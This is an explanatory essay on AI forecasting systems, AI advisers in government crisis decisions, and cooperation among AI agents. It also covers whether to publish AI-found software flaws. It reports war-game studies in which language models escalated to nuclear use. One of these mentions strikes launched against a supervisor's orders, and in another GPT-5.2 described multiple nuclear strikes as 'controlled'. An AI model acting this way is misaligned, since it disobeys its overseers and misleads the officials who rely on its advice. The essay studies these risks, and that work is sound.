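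There is good evidence for part of this. Two companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and two security firms found the same PHP flaw. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall and by a similar amount on cyber tasks. This similarity suggests that attackers gain most of their new abilities from general AI progress and comparatively little from published security research.

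But it matters when adversaries learn about weaknesses, as well as whether they do, and the companies show that they know this by withholding their methods. They would have no reason to withhold them if adversaries would learn just as much just as soon anyway. The reply is a good argument for looking for weaknesses early, but not for publishing them early.

A project can help attackers and still lengthen the defenders' head start, as an example with invented dates shows. Without the project, defenders would get a new search method in 20 months and attackers in 24. With it, defenders get the method now and attackers get it in 7 months. Attackers have the method 17 months sooner, but the defenders' head start grows from 4 months to 7. If repairs halve the number of open flaws every 5 months, the share still open when attackers get the method falls from 57% to 38%. If the team published the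 method immediately, defenders would have no head start, and every flaw would still be open when attackers got it. Even with the longer head start, the earlier date leaves everyone less time to prepare in other ways, such as replacing old software.

The reply is also partly circular when the leading developers make it. Open-weight developers can learn from what the leaders publish and sell, so a lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't show that attackers would have reached the same point on the same date if the leaders had slowed down. The reply is most convincing from a team that runs an existing model on its own code, which gives attackers nothing they don't already have, and much less so from a company that trains the world's most capable hacking model.

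Researchers who argue that flaw finding will improve anyway should apply that argument to their own work. If it is right, defenders will get better flaw finders without these researchers' help, and one more team adds little. That team could probably do more good by making patches easier to trust or quicker to install, where progress is slower and attackers have less to gain.

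## Building and testing an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster is a system that estimates the probability of future events, usually a language model connected to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted such systems to advise leaders in a crisis, such as the minister in the earlier example who mistakes a rival's military exercise for an attack. The best systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters on typical questions from forecasting competitions. There is much less evidence on how well they predict rare disasters or the effects of a policy.

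### From a question to a probability

The builder of an AI forecaster first needs questions whose answers will be clear. "Will tension on the border get worse?" is no use for testing because people may never agree on the answer. "Will either government report an exchange of fire across the border before July 1?" is better, although it leaves open whether a warning shot counts. Even Metaculus, a forecasting website that writes such questions regularly, had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament in spring 2026.

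The system then looks for information. If the question's outcome is already known, the builder has to hide everything published after the date of the simulated forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with searchable news archives. Its system split each question into smaller ones and searched for articles on each. For an election, it might look up campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. A language model then discarded irrelevant articles and summarized the rest, and the forecasting model received the 15 most relevant summaries.

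Next, the system makes several estimates. Halawi and colleagues told the model to restate the question, argue for both outcomes and weigh the arguments. They then had it check its answer for overconfidence and consider how often similar events had happened. Metaculus gives its own bots a similar prompt, with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits its tournaments, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 ended in "no".

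Suppose six runs on the border question give 10%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%. The average is 29%, but dropping the highest and lowest estimates lowers it to 24%, which reduces the effect of a single outlier. Halawi and colleagues combined six estimates with a trimmed average of this kind. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the combined forecast of all 274 bots in a Metaculus tournament was much worse than that of the best ten.

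The last step is to correct the calibration. If events that the system rates at 80% happen 89% of the time, the system is too cautious. A common correction raises the odds to a fixed power, which the builder chooses using past questions. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so a power of 1.5 raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. The same power lowers a forecast of 20% to 11%. Halawi and colleagues found that standard corrections did not help, because their system was already well calibrated.

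### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose a bold forecaster says 90% on each of ten questions and a cautious one says 60%:

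| Events that happen, out of 10 | Average score at 90% | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The bold forecaster scores better if at least eight of the events happen, and otherwise the cautious one does. Over many questions, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the favorites won rather than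 the predicted one in ten, but the forecast is more useful. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the second and 0.0099 for the first.

### Progress since 2022

Early AI forecasters performed poorly. In 2022, Zou and colleagues published Autocast, a set of questions from human forecasting competitions. For each question, a model could use only news published before the forecast date. Halawi and colleagues report that the best Autocast system chose the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the human crowd.

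Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened after the models' training data was supposed to end. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, while the combined human forecasts scored 0.149. Without news articles or special training, the model scored 0.206. Adding the articles lowered the score to 0.186, and training the model on examples of its own successful reasoning lowered it to 0.179, so the news search contributed most of the gain.

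When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system was slightly more accurate, scoring 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240 (lower is better). It did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities even when the evidence justified them. Averaging the two forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone.

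ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In its 2024 results, human experts clearly beat the best model. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117 (lower is better), and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The institute adjusts these scores for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with those from Halawi and colleagues. Superforecasters still led by 0.017, roughly a year's progress at that rate, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

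In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that, as recently as February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to win on this benchmark by 2028.

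Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest AI systems are being compared with a statistical estimate of how those forecasters would do today. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledged that the estimate grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

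Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at about the same time and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026 there were 99 such questions. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the bots' score against the professionals is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie. If the bots say 60% and the professionals say 50%, the bots get about +18 if the event happens and −22 if it doesn't. These are the average scores of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals:

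| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. The teams may still differ, but the spring margin of error, from −4.87 to +2.37, rules out a gap close to that of 2025.

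The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the best bots in these tournaments. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, on August 20. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

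### Where AI leads and where it trails

AI does best when it can look up a long series of numbers and work out how often they change. ForecastBench generates many questions of this kind from data on prices, economic conditions and armed conflicts. AI matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table by July. Questions about one-off events, which ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, depend more on judgment. Only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above superforecasters on those.

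Metaculus found a similar pattern in spring 2026. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so that last figure is weak evidence.

Conditional questions, such as "If the ministry moves troops to the border, will there be an exchange of fire?", are more useful to a government than unconditional ones. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on such questions and were preparing a new test.

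Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not tell the minister what to do. Governments tend to move troops when they expect fighting, so exchanges of fire will often follow troop movements even if the troops prevent some exchanges. To isolate the effect of the troops, the system would have to compare situations that are alike in every other important way. An AI system can consider far more combinations of circumstances than a person can, but no study has shown how well this works. The institute is trying this approach in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

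Forecasters also predict progress in AI poorly. According to Alexander, human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. That surprise alone is weak evidence of bias, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest the bias is real. Governments particularly need good forecasts of AI progress.

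### Does better forecasting make AI more capable?

Capabilities externalities are a particular worry for forecasting because prediction is so close to intelligence. Woodside and Hendrycks replied that forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related in people, and that much of the work is engineering that does not change the underlying model.

Recent results support the reply for projects that improve a model's scaffold, the software around the model that runs its searches, asks for several estimates and combines them. Improving a scaffold makes forecasts better without changing the model. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot with one fixed prompt came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate scaffolds. Metaculus also concluded from a survey of 39 bot makers that scaffolds make a much larger difference once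 everyone uses leading models.

General ability helps forecasting. Metaculus tested eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and every model forecast better at the higher setting. A team therefore can't count the gain from switching to a newer model as its own contribution to safety. It can measure the value of its work by comparing its system with a simple prompt on the same model. The Metaculus result doesn't show that work on forecasting makes models more intelligent.

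The objection is stronger when a team trains the model itself. Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts may teach it to weigh evidence and reason about causes, which would help with almost any task. Paleka and colleagues expected more training of this kind. Two developers of general-purpose models, xAI and Google DeepMind, already enter ForecastBench and could use what they learn in their main products. Teams worried about capabilities externalities should therefore prefer scaffolds to training. However, the advantage over ordinary models may not last long, since Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind specialized forecasters.

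### How tests can mislead

A fair test on future events can take months, so developers often use backtests, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. The score is meaningful only if no information about the outcomes has leaked to the system.

The choice of question can give the answer away. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester already knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used and at least 10% of those in another dataset.

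Searches can also leak information from after the date of a forecast. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, they got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine had probably ranked old pages using newer information. Another page was dated January 2024 but mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff date.

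Testers can reduce these problems by using a fixed archive of old pages and choosing questions that could have resolved either way by now. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) is about measuring leakage and adjusting scores for it. The safest method is still to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

Even live tests can reward copying. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see the current market price, which already combines many people's forecasts. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 and found that none had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that just repeated the price would therefore look excellent while giving a minister no information beyond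 the public price. It would also have no price to repeat for a border clash that no market covers. Paleka and colleagues recommended measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, which would show that such a system adds nothing.

A leaderboard can also rank overconfident systems above well-calibrated ones. Suppose twenty questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A well-calibrated system forecasts 50% on each and scores 0.25. If ten other systems forecast with certainty that one party will win, and ten that the other will, ten of them will score a perfect 0 and rank first. They may do badly after the next election, so testers need results from several separate periods.

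The easiest questions to score are often unimportant. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench has included questions about chess players' ratings, and Metaculus has included questions about podcast rankings. Paleka and colleagues noted that about half of ForecastBench's questions at one point came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Skill at predicting next month's count of violent incidents may not carry over to predicting whether a rival government will back down.

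A forecaster can also contradict itself and still score well. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of an exchange of fire before July and a 20% chance of one before December. The second period includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. If nobody shoots, the two forecasts score 0.09 and 0.04, and the average doesn't reveal the contradiction. A tester can catch it by asking related questions and comparing the answers, without waiting for the outcome. Paleka and colleagues described models as "not very consistent" in 2025. De Neufville says newer ones understand that probabilities must add up to 100%, but a minister could still get incompatible advice from two differently worded questions. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a consistent system can still be wrong.

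### The problem of rare disasters

Woodside and Hendrycks also cited an objection by the writer Nassim Taleb, who argued in *Antifragile* that relying on forecasts leaves people more vulnerable to rare disasters and gives them a false sense of security. A forecaster might earn a government's trust by being right about hundreds of ordinary events, then fail to predict a disaster.

The arithmetic of the Brier score supports this worry. Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 1%, and a system forecasts 0.1%. This tenfold error worsens its expected score by only 0.00008, about 1/200 of the gap between AI and superforecasters in late 2025. Even if the disaster happens, the system scores 0.998, compared with 0.980 for one that forecast 1%.

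Averaging over many questions makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagined a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but is moderately good at the coin tosses, scores about 0.1 and wins. A government that cares about disasters would probably prefer the first forecaster.

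Testers can report rare events separately and add the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When a disaster happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, a much clearer difference. But testers still need enough disasters to tell skill from luck, and nobody has a record of even 300 comparable nuclear crises or pandemics. If each of 300 independent events has a 1% chance, there is still a 5% chance that none will happen, which would make a forecaster who said 0.1% look right.

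In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed testing whether a system could predict pivotal events when given only earlier data. Woodside and Hendrycks later concluded that a test of rare-event forecasting would have to cover decades of history. But today's internet includes accounts of how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended, so a fair test on that event would need a model trained only on earlier text.

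Taleb's objection is therefore much stronger against relying on very small probabilities than against forecasting in general. Border clashes and disease outbreaks happen often enough that testers can check forecasts of them. An estimate of 0.1% for a nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic could be off by a factor of ten and no one could tell, so it is a poor reason to cancel a crisis hotline or run down a vaccine stockpile.

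## Using AI forecasts and advice in government decisions

AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a forecast benefits a government only if it leads someone to make a better decision. The minister in the earlier example mistakes a rival's military exercise for the start of an attack. An accurate probability would help, but the minister could still ask the wrong question, overlook a safer response or disregard the answer.

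Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cold War to argue for AI help, stressing that leaders make the most pivotal decisions during crises. Woodside and Hendrycks cited the Cuban Missile Crisis and wrote that in such crises leaders have little foresight, passions run high, and people decide very quickly on instinct.

Those conditions also make it hard to use an unfamiliar tool well. A minister with an hour to decide has no time to check an AI system's sources, so officials need to practice with the system before a crisis begins.

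Besides forecasts, the 2021 paper proposed an AI adviser to raise points a leader has missed. During the rival's exercise, it might list the people each response would affect and suggest alternatives with their trade-offs. Woodside and Hendrycks hoped it could also point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking, such as calling the rival's exercise a threat but the ministry's own exercises routine.

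Better forecasts could lead governments to take more risks, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, and this could outweigh the forecasts' benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government misreads its rival in 10% of confrontations and a forecaster halves that to 5%. Over a decade with 10 confrontations, the expected number of misreadings falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the government feels safe enough to enter 30 confrontations, the expected number is 1.5, which is more than it was without the forecaster.

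### Framing the question

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a rival's military exercise is cover for an attack. An AI adviser can quickly turn this into narrower questions that staff can check. Will the rival's troops cross the border by Friday? Would they be more likely to cross if the ministry mobilized its own troops? Did the rival set up field hospitals during earlier exercises?

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and gave each model every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

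The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. For three of the eight models, the rate also rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

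Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies. But a minister who calls the exercise "an existential threat" may get more aggressive advice because of that phrase. A simple check is to have a second official write the question independently and to look into any large difference between the answers.

### Getting a forecast and its reasons

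The largest of these trials of AI-assisted forecasting gave encouraging results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant that followed the habits of superforecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

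Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad assistant helped. On the migration question, its forecast was 471% too high, yet the people who used it did about as well as the control group, so they can't simply have copied it. Talking to a stronger model may have made them think harder or given them a rough idea of the right scale. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial did not isolate the cause. The trial also compared a strong model with a weak one, so it doesn't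 directly show how much better people do with AI than without it.

Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, included people with and without AI. The 78 adults worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, but each person entered a separate forecast. Afterward, Ming sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it.

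| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Had no AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. The people who used AI to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. This is worrying because a busy minister might well use AI the same way, to confirm a view already formed. But nine people is a tiny group, and Ming did not assign people to different ways of using AI. Those who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, which may explain their success better than their method does.

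Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. More people reasoned back and forth (30% compared with 21%), but users rated their satisfaction at only about 1 to 2 out of 10. A ministry might find such a tool useful in training, but its staff might not want to use it in a crisis.

A cautious minister might ask several AI systems for a second opinion. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that this adds little if the systems make the same mistakes. On 568 past questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of *ρ*, averaging them leaves this share of the variance in their errors:

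Remaining variance = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) / *n*

Averaging forecasts from three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of the variance, compared with 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human crowds according to Spiro.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The models were also old and had no access to news. Even so, all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. The bias could cause a false alarm for a minister worried about an attack.

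The reasons behind a forecast help the minister only if someone checks them. If the AI system cites satellite images of fuel trucks, an analyst can find out whether the images exist and whether the trucks also appeared during last year's exercise.

### Looking for options nobody has mentioned

Officials in a hurry may think they can only mobilize or wait. An AI adviser can suggest other options within seconds, such as calling the rival's defense minister, asking a neutral state to send observers, or putting some units on alert without moving them.

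Models suggest alternatives when allowed to. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, 28 of 72 about other nuclear questions, and 14 of 24 about arms control. The original arms control choices were only to cooperate or not, and all 14 alternatives proposed cooperation with conditions. Across all the scenarios, most alternatives were variations on the listed options, with conditions attached or a fallback held in reserve. Even so, an official who gives a model a fixed list of options may miss its most useful suggestion.

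Models also overlook some options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. In 329 turns, no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Concessions by both sides helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis, so an adviser that never considers them leaves out options a leader may badly need. Staff can partly correct for this by always asking for the best argument for a concession.

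### Weighing the options

The minister also has to compare what each option would cost. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an attack costs 100 if the army is unprepared and 40 if it has mobilized, and that mobilizing costs 10. If the chance of an attack is *p*:

Cost of waiting = 100*p*

Cost of mobilizing = 10 + 40*p*

Mobilizing is the better choice if *p* is above about 17%. An AI system that corrects a forecast from 15% to 20% therefore changes the decision, but one that corrects it from 5% to 10% only makes the forecast more accurate. At 20%, the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 18 from mobilizing. But if mobilizing alarmed the rival and raised the chance of an attack to 30%, the expected loss from mobilizing would be 22, and waiting would be better. The decision therefore depends on the chance of an attack if the government mobilizes, and AI systems are worse at conditional forecasts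 like this than at ordinary ones. It also depends on the size of each loss, which is for the minister to judge.

An AI adviser can do this arithmetic and show which assumption matters most. But an adviser that favors force would be dangerous, and several simulations suggest that models do favor it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The team tested five models and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

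All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. The team suggested that the models may have learned this behavior from research on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down, but did not test this explanation.

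The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. In Payne's simulations, Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents made its action more extreme than the one it chose.

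In Payne's war games, deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The result still matters for real crises, where leaders often face a deadline.

Models might be less aggressive as advisers than as players in these games. Rivera and colleagues had models act for nations, and Payne's games ended with a winner, which may encourage aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend an action to someone else, they suggested using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Few of these studies compared models with people. One that did, a 2024 study summarized in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*,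 found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Simple instructions can make language models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

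Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature, which goes further than their evidence supports. They tested one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Their result also means that an official can change the advice a great deal with a few words, and an official who wants a confrontation could choose words that favor one.

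### Making the decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Such promises don't prevent leaders from relying too much on AI advice. Rivera and colleagues worried that leaders might carry out an AI system's proposals with little thought, which would effectively leave the decisions to the system.

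People follow AI advice closely in other settings. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans with or without AI advice. A quarter of the plans written after advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of those written without advice. Copying is reasonable if the advice is good, so this figure alone doesn't show that people relied on the advice too much.

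People can err by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied both errors by giving cadets at the US Military Academy and similar members of the public help from an algorithm or a human analyst in an imaginary target-identification task. It found some evidence that the cadets were better at judging when to rely on AI. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment could not prove this.

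An AI adviser might also persuade a minister of something false. In large experiments published in *Science*, the AI Security Institute and its partners had British adults discuss political issues with language models. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The participants were not officials with staff to check facts, but a briefing full of specific facts looks well researched, and a minister in a hurry may have little more protection than the participants did.

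Reassuring language can make an extreme proposal seem moderate. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its plan for multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A minister who read only the summary might not realize how drastic the plan was. One safeguard is to have staff restate each proposal in plain words and explain what would happen if the rival misunderstood it.

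Another common suggestion is for leaders to write down their own estimate before they see the AI system's, which makes it easier to notice when they are deferring to it. In Ming's pilot, however, the people who started with a guess and used AI to check it were the worst forecasters. A ministry could reduce this risk by asking the system for the strongest evidence against the minister's estimate rather than whether it is right.

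### Recording and reviewing the decision

AI can help keep a record by transcribing meetings and noting who proposed what. The record should include the exact question put to the model, the model's version, every answer it gave, and the reasons for the final choice.

Keeping every answer is important because models often answer the same prompt differently. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, which ran each prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a threat 10% of the time, an official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Without a full record, the official could show the minister only that answer.

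Later, reviewers can compare the forecasts with events, and an AI system could search hundreds of old decisions for repeated mistakes. Judging a single decision is much harder. Suppose the system gave a 20% chance of an attack, the minister mobilized, and no attack came. The mobilization may have prevented an attack, or none may have been planned. An AI system asked to explain the outcome could write a convincing case for either explanation.

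A ministry would learn more from frequent, smaller decisions, such as where to send emergency supplies before a storm, than from crises. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,148 participants to detect a small improvement reliably, and no government has nearly that many comparable crises to study.

### Evidence that decisions improve

There is now plenty of evidence about how accurate AI forecasts are, a little about whether people forecast better with AI, and almost none about whether governments make better decisions with it. The studies by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Ming scored forecasts, but nobody in them had to act on one. The crisis simulations measured what models did or recommended, and Jensen and colleagues left the effect on human decisions to future research.

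Better forecasts can come with a worse result on another measure. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of businesses that used AI to forecast demand for their products. The forecasts became more accurate and the businesses wasted less, but their sales fell. A government could make a similar trade-off without noticing, for example by avoiding false alarms but responding late to a real attack.

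Governments have started using language models without waiting for better evidence. Rivera and colleagues cite a news report that the US Defense Department was testing five of them for military planning in July 2023. Two years later, Elbaum and Panter wrote that US national security agencies had begun using commercial models and that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for crises and choose a course of action. In 2026, Jensen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, wrote that such models were entering defense work. None of the three papers reports an evaluation of whether these tools improved officials' decisions.

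Wargames with real officials would be a practical way to test how AI advice affects their decisions. Researchers could randomly give half of the teams an AI adviser and then compare how many options each team considered, whether it noticed errors planted in the advice, and how often it escalated. The scenario would have to be a false alarm in some games and the start of a real attack in others, because an adviser that always recommended waiting would get a perfect score if every scenario were a false alarm.

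## Training and testing AI agents for cooperation

AI agents increasingly deal with agents that work for other users. Even when each agent serves its own user well, together they can leave everyone worse off. Researchers in cooperative AI try to prevent this.

### How loyal agents can produce a bad result

Suppose two rival companies each use an AI agent to watch for attacks on their networks. An agent that spots an attack can warn the other company or keep quiet. A warning helps the rival, but it also reveals that attackers got in, which could cost the sender customers. Here are some invented payoffs, with the first company's listed first:

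| | Second company warns | Second company keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| First company warns | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company keeps quiet | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company gets 5 instead of 3 by keeping quiet if the other company warns, and 1 instead of 0 if the other company keeps quiet. Each agent therefore does best for its owner by keeping quiet, and both companies get 1, although they would each get 3 if both warned. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so making the agents more loyal wouldn't help.

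Cooperation can be worthwhile if the companies expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each agent follows a "grim trigger" strategy, in which it warns the other company until that company keeps quiet once, and then never warns it again. Let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

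Value of always warning = 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

Value of keeping quiet from now on = 5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Warning is at least as good as keeping quiet when *δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Keeping quiet gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, so warning is the better choice only if later rounds count for enough. Warning is worth 15 points and keeping quiet 9 at *δ* = 0.8, compared with 4.3 and 5.4 at *δ* = 0.3.

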